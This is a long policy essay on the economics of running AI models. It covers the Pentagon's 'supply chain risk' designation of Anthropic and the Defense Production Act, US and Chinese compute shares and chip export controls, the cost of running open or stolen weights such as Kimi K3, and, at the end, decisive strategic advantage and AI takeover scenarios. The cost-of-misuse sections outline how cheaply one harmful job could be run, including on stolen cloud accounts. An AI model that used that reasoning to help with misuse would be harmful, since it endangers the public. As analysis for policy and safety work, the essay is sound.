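The Pentagon started using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's contract prohibited using it for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. According to the appeals court's account, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" by the 27th, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

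At that meeting, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic didn't give in. AP reported that officials were also considering labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation that lets an agency exclude a supplier it regards as a security danger. Rozenshtein pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, since together they implied that Claude was essential to national defence and that its maker was a danger to national defence.

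The Pentagon had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, but it chose the designation instead and banned the company from doing so. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, which he formalized on 3 March. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

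Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a ban that extended well beyond the military and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. The court called the government's evidence for these actions "slim". Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the judge found the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising the Pentagon's views on AI.

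The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and declined in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judicial interference in military purchasing during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the department had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work.

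On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In March, Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted more confidently that the designation would not survive in court (*Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, 2026). Their prediction has so far held in California but not in Washington.

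The Pentagon already had Claude and wanted to use it for things that Anthropic had ruled out, so twice as many chips would not have settled the dispute. Rozenshtein notes that priority access was not at issue. In April, the White House complained that new Mythos customers might slow the government's own use, which is much closer to the problem that priority ratings are meant to solve.

### Could the Act compel a company to change its model?

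The government's legal position weakens as its demands go beyond priority access. Rozenshtein distinguishes two further demands the government could have made of Anthropic.

The government could have demanded the same Claude without the contractual restrictions. It would argue that the weights and abilities are unchanged, so this is an existing product on different terms, and that the Act lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic would reply that its restrictions are part of the service, that it does not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone, and that a supplier may refuse a buyer who rejects its regular terms. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power makes the government's argument the stronger one, though neither side has an easy case.

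Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they don't normally produce. But he argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly, and it didn't. The Supreme Court has also been sceptical of presidents who claim vast powers under vague laws. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, and that Congress plainly meant to allow some compulsion.

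Forced retraining also raises a free speech question. If a developer's choices about how its model behaves are editorial decisions, an order to remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance might force Anthropic to express values it rejects. Courts haven't settled whether training a model counts as speech.

A threat can work even if none of these questions is resolved. A company that received an order would probably have to comply under protest while it sought relief in court. Other developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Anthropic's refusal shows that such pressure can fail, but its loss of Pentagon business gives other suppliers a reason to agree.

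### Should the government go first?

In an emergency, the government can get AI capacity faster by requiring priority than by offering more money. Suppose a foreign state attacks the electricity grid, and the only model that can find the flaws quickly has no free capacity. The government could try to outbid existing customers, but they may have contracts, and the provider could face lawsuits for breaking them. A rated order takes priority over those contracts and protects the provider from such lawsuits, all within days or hours. It is also far less drastic than seizure, because the provider keeps control of its model and the government pays the normal price.

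The most serious objection is that officials could use the Defense Production Act to reward friends or punish critics. After Hegseth's threat, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to using the Act against Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes Warren as saying that Congress had not passed the Act so that Trump and Hegseth could "extort American companies". Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of "national defense" to subsidise favoured industries.

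Recent spending under the Act partly supports this worry. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million award for a gas pipeline, announced about two weeks before the midterm elections alongside a Republican congressman in a close race. Priority ratings work differently from the funding powers used for this award, but they give officials similar discretion. A company that lost its AI service because of a rating would also find it harder to trace the loss to a political decision than a company whose rival received an award.

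The effect on investment is less certain. Defence suppliers receive hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year and still build factories. A provider that receives the normal price loses little immediate revenue, but it may lose customers. A hospital that relies on one model would have good reason to keep a second supplier, and a foreign bank might prefer a supplier outside the United States.

When capacity is full, a government order will almost certainly harm other users, as it did Tepezza's patients. H.R. 7688, a bill before the US Congress, would reduce the risk by tying Title I to declared emergencies, although presidents declare national emergencies themselves. The bill would also stop the government from controlling the civilian distribution of any "material" for more than a year, with one possible extension of 180 days. If prices kept falling five- to tenfold a year, the rate Gundlach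 and colleagues found, a given AI capability would become 11 to 32 times cheaper in those eighteen months, so an order could still outlast the shortage that justified it. This limit might not help AI users at all, because the Act treats materials and services separately, and running a model for a customer looks much more like a service.

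## China, the United States and countries without large data centres

A government can use a priority rating to move copies of an expensive model from one user to another only if it has authority over the accelerators that run them. Few governments have authority over many accelerators. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, China has perhaps a tenth, and most other countries rent it from foreign companies or go without.

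### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that the Horinger centre has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. SpaceX owns the chips in Colossus 2 and shares them with Anthropic and Cursor.

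Cottier and Bye worked mainly from satellite photographs. Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so a data centre's cooling equipment roughly indicates how much power its computers can use. One zone of the Horinger campus had far too little cooling for AI chips, so they left it out. The other two zones had four finished buildings, with enough cooling for about 286 megawatts of computers. Fan blades looked blurred in the photographs, a sign that they were turning, which helped to show that three of the buildings were in use.

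They then estimated which chips were inside, using estimates of Huawei's sales and assuming four months between sale and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the whole site comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the 1,112,000 that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives for the Tennessee site.

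The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or from 3% to 13% of Colossus 2. The 7% estimate is therefore quite uncertain, but even at the top of that range Horinger has far less computing power than Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also estimates the site's power use at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. The table divides the power use and cost of this site and of Colossus 2 by the number of copies each could run, counting one accelerator as one H100-equivalent.

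| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies, at 100 accelerators each | 810 | 11,120 |
| Copies, at one accelerator each | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for one 100-accelerator copy | 210 kilowatts | 85 kilowatts |
| Cost of building capacity for that copy | $7.9 million | $3.2 million |

Running a copy at Horinger takes about two and a half times as much electricity and money as running one in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Colossus 2 should have passed 1.8 million well before then.

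Horinger is a poor guide to China's total capacity, though. It had only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold, so most of the country's capacity is elsewhere.

### Each country's share

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where AI chips have gone. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, according to Epoch AI, but many are weaker models.

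Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Applying Epoch AI's shares to that total gives a rough number of copies for each country:

| | Share | H100-equivalents | Copies at 100 accelerators each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.3 million | 123,000 |
| China | 10% | 1.7 million | 17,000 |
| Everyone else | 18% | 3.1 million | 31,000 |

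These are upper limits, because no country would stop all its other AI work to run one model.

The shares also depend on which chips are counted. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but that figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by then (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total and eight times the capacity of Horinger. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems.

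### Export controls as a limit on use

Chip export controls may be better at limiting how many copies of a strong model China can run than at stopping it from training one, the purpose people usually discuss. A developer can train a model on chips that it has smuggled in or rented for a few months, but it needs more chips to serve each additional user. A developer with 50,000 accelerators could train a very good model but run only 500 copies at once if each copy needed 100 accelerators. If each needed only one, it could run 50,000 copies, and the controls would hardly matter.

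The United States loosened one part of its export controls and tightened another in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China at half the amount shipped to American customers, forbids military use, and requires buyers to screen remote users.

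China's government then held up the imports. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained roughly 10,000. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile could run 6,000 costly copies, more than seven times as many as Horinger. The shortage is therefore partly China's own choice, presumably because Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Supporters of the controls think larger sales would be a serious mistake for the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

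The tighter part took effect on 19 November and concerns chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Like the supercomputer controls of the 1990s, the rule uses a threshold of peak speed, set at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide the equivalent of about 760 H100s without triggering the rule, enough to run seven copies of a model that needs 100 accelerators or 760 copies of a model that needs one. The rule may therefore have little effect on a Chinese start-up whose model needs few chips, while a company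 trying to sell a model that needs many from Malaysia would need a licence almost at once.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) cites reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

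Enforcement of chip export controls has been weak so far. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) also traces restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities.

### How Chinese developers manage with fewer chips

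A country short of chips can try to build models that need fewer of them. On the figures above, China could run as many copies as the United States if its model needed 14 accelerators per copy and the American one needed 100. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that more efficient algorithms alone cut the price of achieving a given test score about threefold a year, so a sevenfold saving would take a little under two years. China could therefore run as many copies at a roughly two-year-old level of ability as the United States runs at the newest level, though American companies could by then run far more copies at the older level.

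Hardware may have pushed Chinese developers in the same direction. According to an analysis on longform.social, the best Nvidia server they can legally use has eight H200s with a total of 1.128 terabytes of fast memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, nearly fills it. Nvidia's newer systems join 72 chips and can hold much larger models, but the United States has never approved them for China. The analysis suggests that "bigger doesn't help" is a convenient conclusion for companies that couldn't run a bigger model economically.

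Huawei offers a way around that limit by connecting thousands of its own chips into one system. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are starting to train them. But Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that in September the company put off selling its AI chips abroad. Foreign customers who hoped for an alternative to Nvidia will have to wait behind Chinese buyers.

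*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor and which China has only begun to make in quantity. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output, so Huawei's share could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's even as Huawei makes more. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China makes would raise that to only 11%.

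China's six leading AI companies also earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would struggle to buy as many chips even if the United States lifted every restriction. This makes it hard to say how much of the chip shortage comes from export controls.

### Countries that rely on someone else's chips

Only 32 countries have the very large data centres that cloud-based AI needs, according to Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*. They worry that poorer countries will depend on models built for other people and run on machines those countries can't inspect or control.

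AI weather forecasting, which Mozaffari and colleagues study, suggests that chips would solve only part of the problem. The models are fairly cheap to run, but rich regions have gained disproportionately in accuracy, partly because poor regions have fewer weather stations to supply data. The team cites research showing that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country is more accurate than a one-day forecast in a poor one.

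A government doesn't necessarily control the data centres in its country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish activities on a country's territory from those of companies based there, and note that neither gives the government control. For example, the November rule requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts American-owned buyers. An American company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can.

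Even rich allies of the United States could not count on access to Mythos in 2026. British and European testers got access late or not at all, and foreign organisations lost it in June. At most, these allies had permission to use a model on Anthropic's terms, and either the company or the American government could withdraw that permission.

Several governments hope that having their own computing capacity would make them less dependent. At Colossus 2's cost, $1 billion buys enough capacity to run about 310 copies of a model that needs 100 accelerators per copy. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories", shared sites with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips matched the ones in Colossus 2, at about 2.5 H100-equivalents each, one site could run 2,500 copies and all five could run 12,500, slightly more than Colossus 2 could run in June 2026.

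A European data centre can run copies of any open-weight model, or of a closed model if its developer agrees to install it there. It could not have run Mythos 5.1 for Britain's AI Security Institute, because only Anthropic had the weights. A country's own data centres help most when computing is scarce or expensive, and hardly at all when a developer refuses access.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* argues that if Europe had a meaningful share of the world's AI computing, foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off its access to AI, because Europe could retaliate. This seems plausible, but the threat would work only if European governments could take computing capacity away from the companies using it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing, so American companies would probably own many of the chips in Europe. European governments would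 need a law like the US Defense Production Act, and would have to be willing to use it against an ally.

### Does computing power decide national power?

*More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, who argues that "compute advantage compounds into a broader economic advantage over time." The argument is strongest if human-level AI is costly to run. A country with seven times as many accelerators as another would then have seven times as much AI labour, and could use some of it to develop better chips and models.

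This argument is much weaker if models are cheap to run. If each copy needed only one accelerator, China could run 1.7 million copies, which might be more than its companies know how to use. The speed at which businesses adopt AI would then matter more than the number of chips. China can also gain influence without gaining chips. Hugging Face describes a possible future in which open models put China at the centre of the world's AI development. For example, a Brazilian company that runs a Chinese model on Nvidia hardware builds its business around Chinese technology, even though it adds nothing to China's computing capacity.

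Electricity is China's other advantage. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that its huge power construction programme could help narrow the gap. It probably can't yet, because even at Horinger's poor efficiency, all of China's AI chips would need only about 3.6 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the country's generating capacity. Extra power stations won't help until China has more chips. American developers are closer to being limited by power. To power Colossus 2 quickly, its owner installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. A contributor to the online discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, if it masters the most advanced chipmaking equipment while America runs short of power. Nobody can predict with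 much confidence when that manufacturing breakthrough will come.

National totals are least informative about military power. The National Security Agency has used Mythos, and other American developers have reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, but the number of copies the armed forces can run isn't public. Even less is known about China. A US government notice in the Federal Register cites a 2024 intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and "intelligent weapons platforms", and lists radar, jamming and signals intelligence among the possible uses. China's government can hold up 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, so it can presumably also decide who gets the chips already in the country. It wouldn't need many for a small planning or codebreaking staff. Horinger's 810 costly copies, working at human speed around the clock, would do as much each day as about 2,400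 people working eight-hour shifts.

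## Open and stolen models: does the cost of running them prevent misuse?

A government or a criminal with accelerators still needs a model to run on them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a thief might copy the weights of a closed one. Either way, they avoid the cost of training but have to pay for every hour the model runs. If the first human-level systems are costly to run, their weights will be worth less to a thief, and publishing them will have less effect. The high running cost protects against some kinds of misuse but does very little to prevent others.

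### What a thief saves

Ord imagines that developers stop increasing training at about the level of GPT-5 and instead use a hundred times more inference on each task. Inference would make up most of the cost of using a model at scale, and someone who stole the weights would still have to pay for it. Open-weight models that need this much inference would also be less attractive than equally capable ones that need little. Ord therefore expects both the benefits and the risks of open release to shrink somewhat.

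This table adds an invented training cost of $1 billion to the earlier examples of copies that cost $3 and $300 an hour.

| Use | Running cost | Running cost plus training | Share of the total that a thief avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 copies for a year at $3 an hour | $0.26 billion | $1.26 billion | 79% |
| 10,000 copies for a year at $300 an hour | $26.3 billion | $27.3 billion | 4% |
| One copy for 100 hours at $300 an hour | $30,000 | Just over $1 billion | Almost 100% |

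A thief who sold access to the cheap model would have about a fifth of the developer's costs and could easily undercut the developer. With the costly model, the thief would save only 4%, which gives little reason to run a business on stolen property.

Ord makes an exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons. They can pay for a lot of inference because they don't need it often. Heavy inference may even increase this risk, because it lets weaker models reach the performance they need. A model that seemed safe at its normal setting might not be safe if someone pays for a hundred times more inference on a single task.

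### One job or ten thousand copies

Running one copy for 100 hours at $300 an hour costs $30,000. In that time, a copy that works at human speed would do twelve and a half days' work, and one that works ten times faster would do about six months' work. Many criminal groups and some individuals could afford this.

Running 10,000 copies for a year costs about $26 billion and takes a million accelerators, which is more than half the number Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's data centres held. No criminal group could rent that many, and the suppliers would notice if one tried.

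Between these extremes, a profit-seeking criminal, like a business, would have to decide whether an hour of the copy's work is worth more than $300. Fraud that relies on contacting huge numbers of people earns very little per message, so a costly copy would probably lose money on it. Propaganda often earns nothing. A cheap, weaker model may already be good enough for both, in which case the price of the best one doesn't matter. But a criminal who expects to steal $1 million can easily justify spending $30,000, and someone who wants to kill people doesn't need the work to be profitable.

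High running costs are therefore effective against mass use and rival commercial services, but they do little to prevent rare, carefully chosen acts, which may include the most harmful ones.

High running costs may also hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can run a copy of the model for 100 hours and stop, but an organisation that wants a copy to monitor its systems all year would pay $2.6 million.

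### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Kimi K3 is a real example of these costs. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the model's weights in late July 2026. At 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model so far, but Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model performed worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, or 3.7%, for each token. Most of the weights belong to 896 groups called experts, and K3 uses 16 of them for each token. The selection changes from one token to the next, so all the experts have to stay in fast memory. K3 therefore needs about as much computation as a model with 104 billion weights, but as much memory as one with 2.8 trillion.

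The files take up 1.56 terabytes. Featherless, which hosts open-weight models, calculates that loading them takes at least 12 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The chips come in servers of eight, so a user needs two servers, which cost about $740,000 to buy. Renting them costs about $50,100 a month at the median price of $4.29 per chip-hour, or $35,000 at the lowest price Featherless found. Featherless sells hosting as an alternative, but the monthly totals follow directly from the hourly prices.

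Sixteen chips is close to the minimum. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64, which would cost about $200,000 a month at the same median price but could serve many more users at once.

Compressed versions store each weight less precisely to save memory. Featherless lists five versions of K3:

| File size | H200s needed to hold the weights | Monthly rent, in servers of eight | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
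| 1.56 terabytes | 12 | $50,100 | Nothing |
| 1.51 terabytes | 11 | $50,100 | Very little |
| 861 gigabytes | 7 | $25,000 | Measurably worse at long reasoning |
| 594 gigabytes | 5 | $25,000 | So much that the original's test scores no longer apply |
| 466 gigabytes | 4 | $25,000 | The most of any version |

The cheapest version of K3 worth using halves the rent, but it is worse at long chains of reasoning, which a person attempting one very difficult task would need most. Compression saved much more on the earlier Kimi K2, which had about a trillion weights. The draft study *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts the cost of running K2 at $29,000 a month at full precision and $6,500 compressed. Compression saves less on K3 because Moonshot trained it to work with most of its weights already compressed to four bits each.

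### The price of running it privately

Someone who rents the hardware to run one copy of a model can use it to run several at once. In a test posted on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, a user ran K3 on 16 H200 GPUs. With one request at a time, the model produced 16.8 tokens a second, about twice Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. With 54 requests at once, it produced 147 tokens a second in total, so each copy ran at about a third of the estimated human speed.

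At the median rent, the 16 chips cost $69 an hour. If 54 copies share them, each copy costs $1.27 an hour, and an hour of thinking at human speed costs about $4. K3 is cheap by that measure. The barrier is the minimum purchase, because a user who wants only one copy still has to rent all 16 chips.

Hosting firms remove that barrier by sharing the chips among many customers. Featherless sells access to K3 through a plan that starts at $50 a month. At launch, Moonshot AI charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. At those prices, the code search that cost $500 with Mythos Preview in April would have cost $60 with K3, if K3 used the same number of tokens.

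Running the model privately costs far more than buying its output from Moonshot AI. At 147 tokens a second, the 16 chips would produce about 386 million tokens in a month. Renting the chips for that month costs $50,100, about nine times the roughly $5,800 Moonshot AI would have charged for the same output. A well-run service would narrow this gap, because the user's test had not reached the chips' limit and H200s can't process K3's number format directly.

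A company may pay the difference to keep its data private, and someone planning a crime would do so to avoid a host that could notice the requests and close the account. Renting the 16 chips for 100 hours costs about $6,900, which such a person could still afford.

Someone who can wait for results can spend less on hardware. K3 can run from a computer's ordinary memory, without accelerators, but Featherless estimates that it would then generate at most about 11 tokens a second, and far fewer in practice. That is too slow for a commercial service but tolerable for a single job that can take weeks.

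### How far open models trail closed ones

The cost of running an open-weight model matters only if the model can do the job. In early 2026, open-weight models lagged behind the leading models by an average of four months, or eight points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open-weight models may be further behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its July analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found a gap of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

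The open models AISI tested also cost less to run than the older closed models they matched. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On a similar set of tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures are based on the developers' advertised prices, so a private user would pay more.

Cost did not stop the open models in AISI's long test, a simulated attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. Each attempt with GLM-5.2 cost around $46, and the model got stuck partway through. Paying for more tokens would not necessarily have got it further.

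The gap may change quickly, and AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview's large jump in April. If the six- to seven-month gap applied to that jump, an open equivalent would have been due in October or November.

Moonshot AI released an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the company then released the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more training, so it should need about the same hardware. Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that it ranked behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's index. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. K3.1 Pro costs a third less than K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

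### What weakens the barrier

Falling prices will probably weaken the cost barrier more than anything else. This table shows how the cost of the two $300-an-hour examples would change if prices fell five- to tenfold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found.

| Years after the capability appears | One copy for 100 hours | 10,000 copies for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $30,000 | $26 billion |
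| 1 | $3,000–6,000 | $2.6–5.3 billion |
| 2 | $300–1,200 | $260 million–1.1 billion |
| 3 | $30–240 | $26–210 million |

After three years, a rich criminal organisation might be able to afford even the mass use. Costs might fall more slowly for someone who kept using the same stolen weights, because part of the decline comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. But that person could switch to a newer open model.

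Distillation can lower costs sooner. Someone who has a large model's weights can use its answers to train a smaller model that is cheaper to run. Anthropic tries to detect customers who collect Fable's answers for this purpose, but no developer can do that once the model is running on somebody else's chips.

Some small models are already strong. Yotta Labs (2026) considers two H200s the realistic minimum for running DeepSeek V4 Flash. Renting them at the median price would cost about $6,300 a month, an eighth of the cost of running K3. In Moonshot AI's own test of exploiting software flaws, the newer DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, and the released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81%. If V4.1-Flash is about as large as V4 Flash, we can't rely on the cost of running the biggest open model to prevent misuse.

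Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Even the smallest version of K3 needs about 15 times as much memory as the largest such card has, but a later and much smaller model might do the same work.

Renting chips makes a short job affordable because the user doesn't have to spend $740,000 on hardware first. A stolen cloud account weakens the barrier further because its owner gets the bill. A large company might not notice an extra $30,000 in charges until the job had finished, but it would almost certainly notice the use of a million accelerators. Stolen accounts therefore help mainly with small jobs, which cost already did little to prevent.

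Running costs deter states less than other thieves. A government with its own data centres has already paid for the chips, and Horinger alone could run 810 copies of a costly model. If those chips are running a weaker domestic model, the government could run the stolen one instead and get better work from them without buying more. It might also want the weights to study a rival's methods or to train its own models, neither of which would need many copies.

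### Weight security and open release

The main rules of 2025 and 2026 on weight security don't depend on what a model costs to run. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased weights from theft. The EU's AI Act requires cybersecurity protection for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. In January 2025 the US government announced export controls on the weights of some closed models, also based on training compute, but it abandoned the rule that May.

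Most of them also do little about open release. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but so far doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Closed models get this review even though their developers can still monitor and block users. The developer of an open model permanently loses those options, as AISI points out, because other people keep and share copies.

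Moonshot AI considered capability when it released K3.1 Pro, and there is no sign that running costs affected the decision. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting software flaws. The released version solved 81%, still far more than K3's 33.3%. DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released version, so removing the material probably made little difference to what an attacker could download.

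Restricting open release would also make it harder for defenders to use these models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and that its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, who thinks the industry shouldn't publish dangerous capabilities, considers this overstated because attackers adapt much faster than institutions such as hospitals. High running costs would strengthen Papadatos's argument, since a hospital might have to pay for protection all year while its attackers paid for only a few days of use.

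High running costs are a poor reason to relax security around model weights. They make stolen weights less valuable commercially, but states and people with a single harmful goal would still have reason to steal them, and companies have most reason to worry about those thieves.

Costs could be more useful for deciding how thoroughly to test a model before publishing its weights. A closed model's developer can limit how much inference a customer uses, but nobody can limit a downloaded model this way. Tests should therefore allow at least as much inference as a determined user could afford. The $30,000 in the earlier example would pay for about 650 of AISI's $46 attempts with GLM-5.2, while AISI made ten attempts with each model. A developer could keep raising the test budget until further spending stopped improving the results. It would have to do this before release, because it can't withdraw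 the weights afterwards.

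## Could a few expensive copies give one actor lasting dominance?

High running costs make it hard for rivals and thieves to use a human-level AI on a large scale, so its first owner might have far more AI labour than anyone else for a year or two. Most arguments that an early lead in AI could become permanent control of the world assume millions of cheap copies. An owner with 10,000 expensive copies would have about as much labour as a large intelligence agency. That might help someone seize power in one country, but is probably not enough to dominate all the others.

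### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter (2014), defines it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". The power to destroy every rival doesn't meet this definition if they can destroy you in return. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that domination may require safety from future attacks as well as present ones. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't control the Soviet Union.

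Bostrom imagines a developer that builds advanced AI first and uses it to improve the next version, which is better at making further improvements. In his historical examples, the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead. But if progress is accelerating, a lead of a few months can mean an enormous difference in ability. The leader might reach superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, while the second project is still well short of it. The leader could then stop its rivals from catching up.

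In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is only two months ahead of China in August 2027. But its AI has made algorithmic research 25 times faster, so a two-month lead equals about four years of algorithmic research at the old pace.

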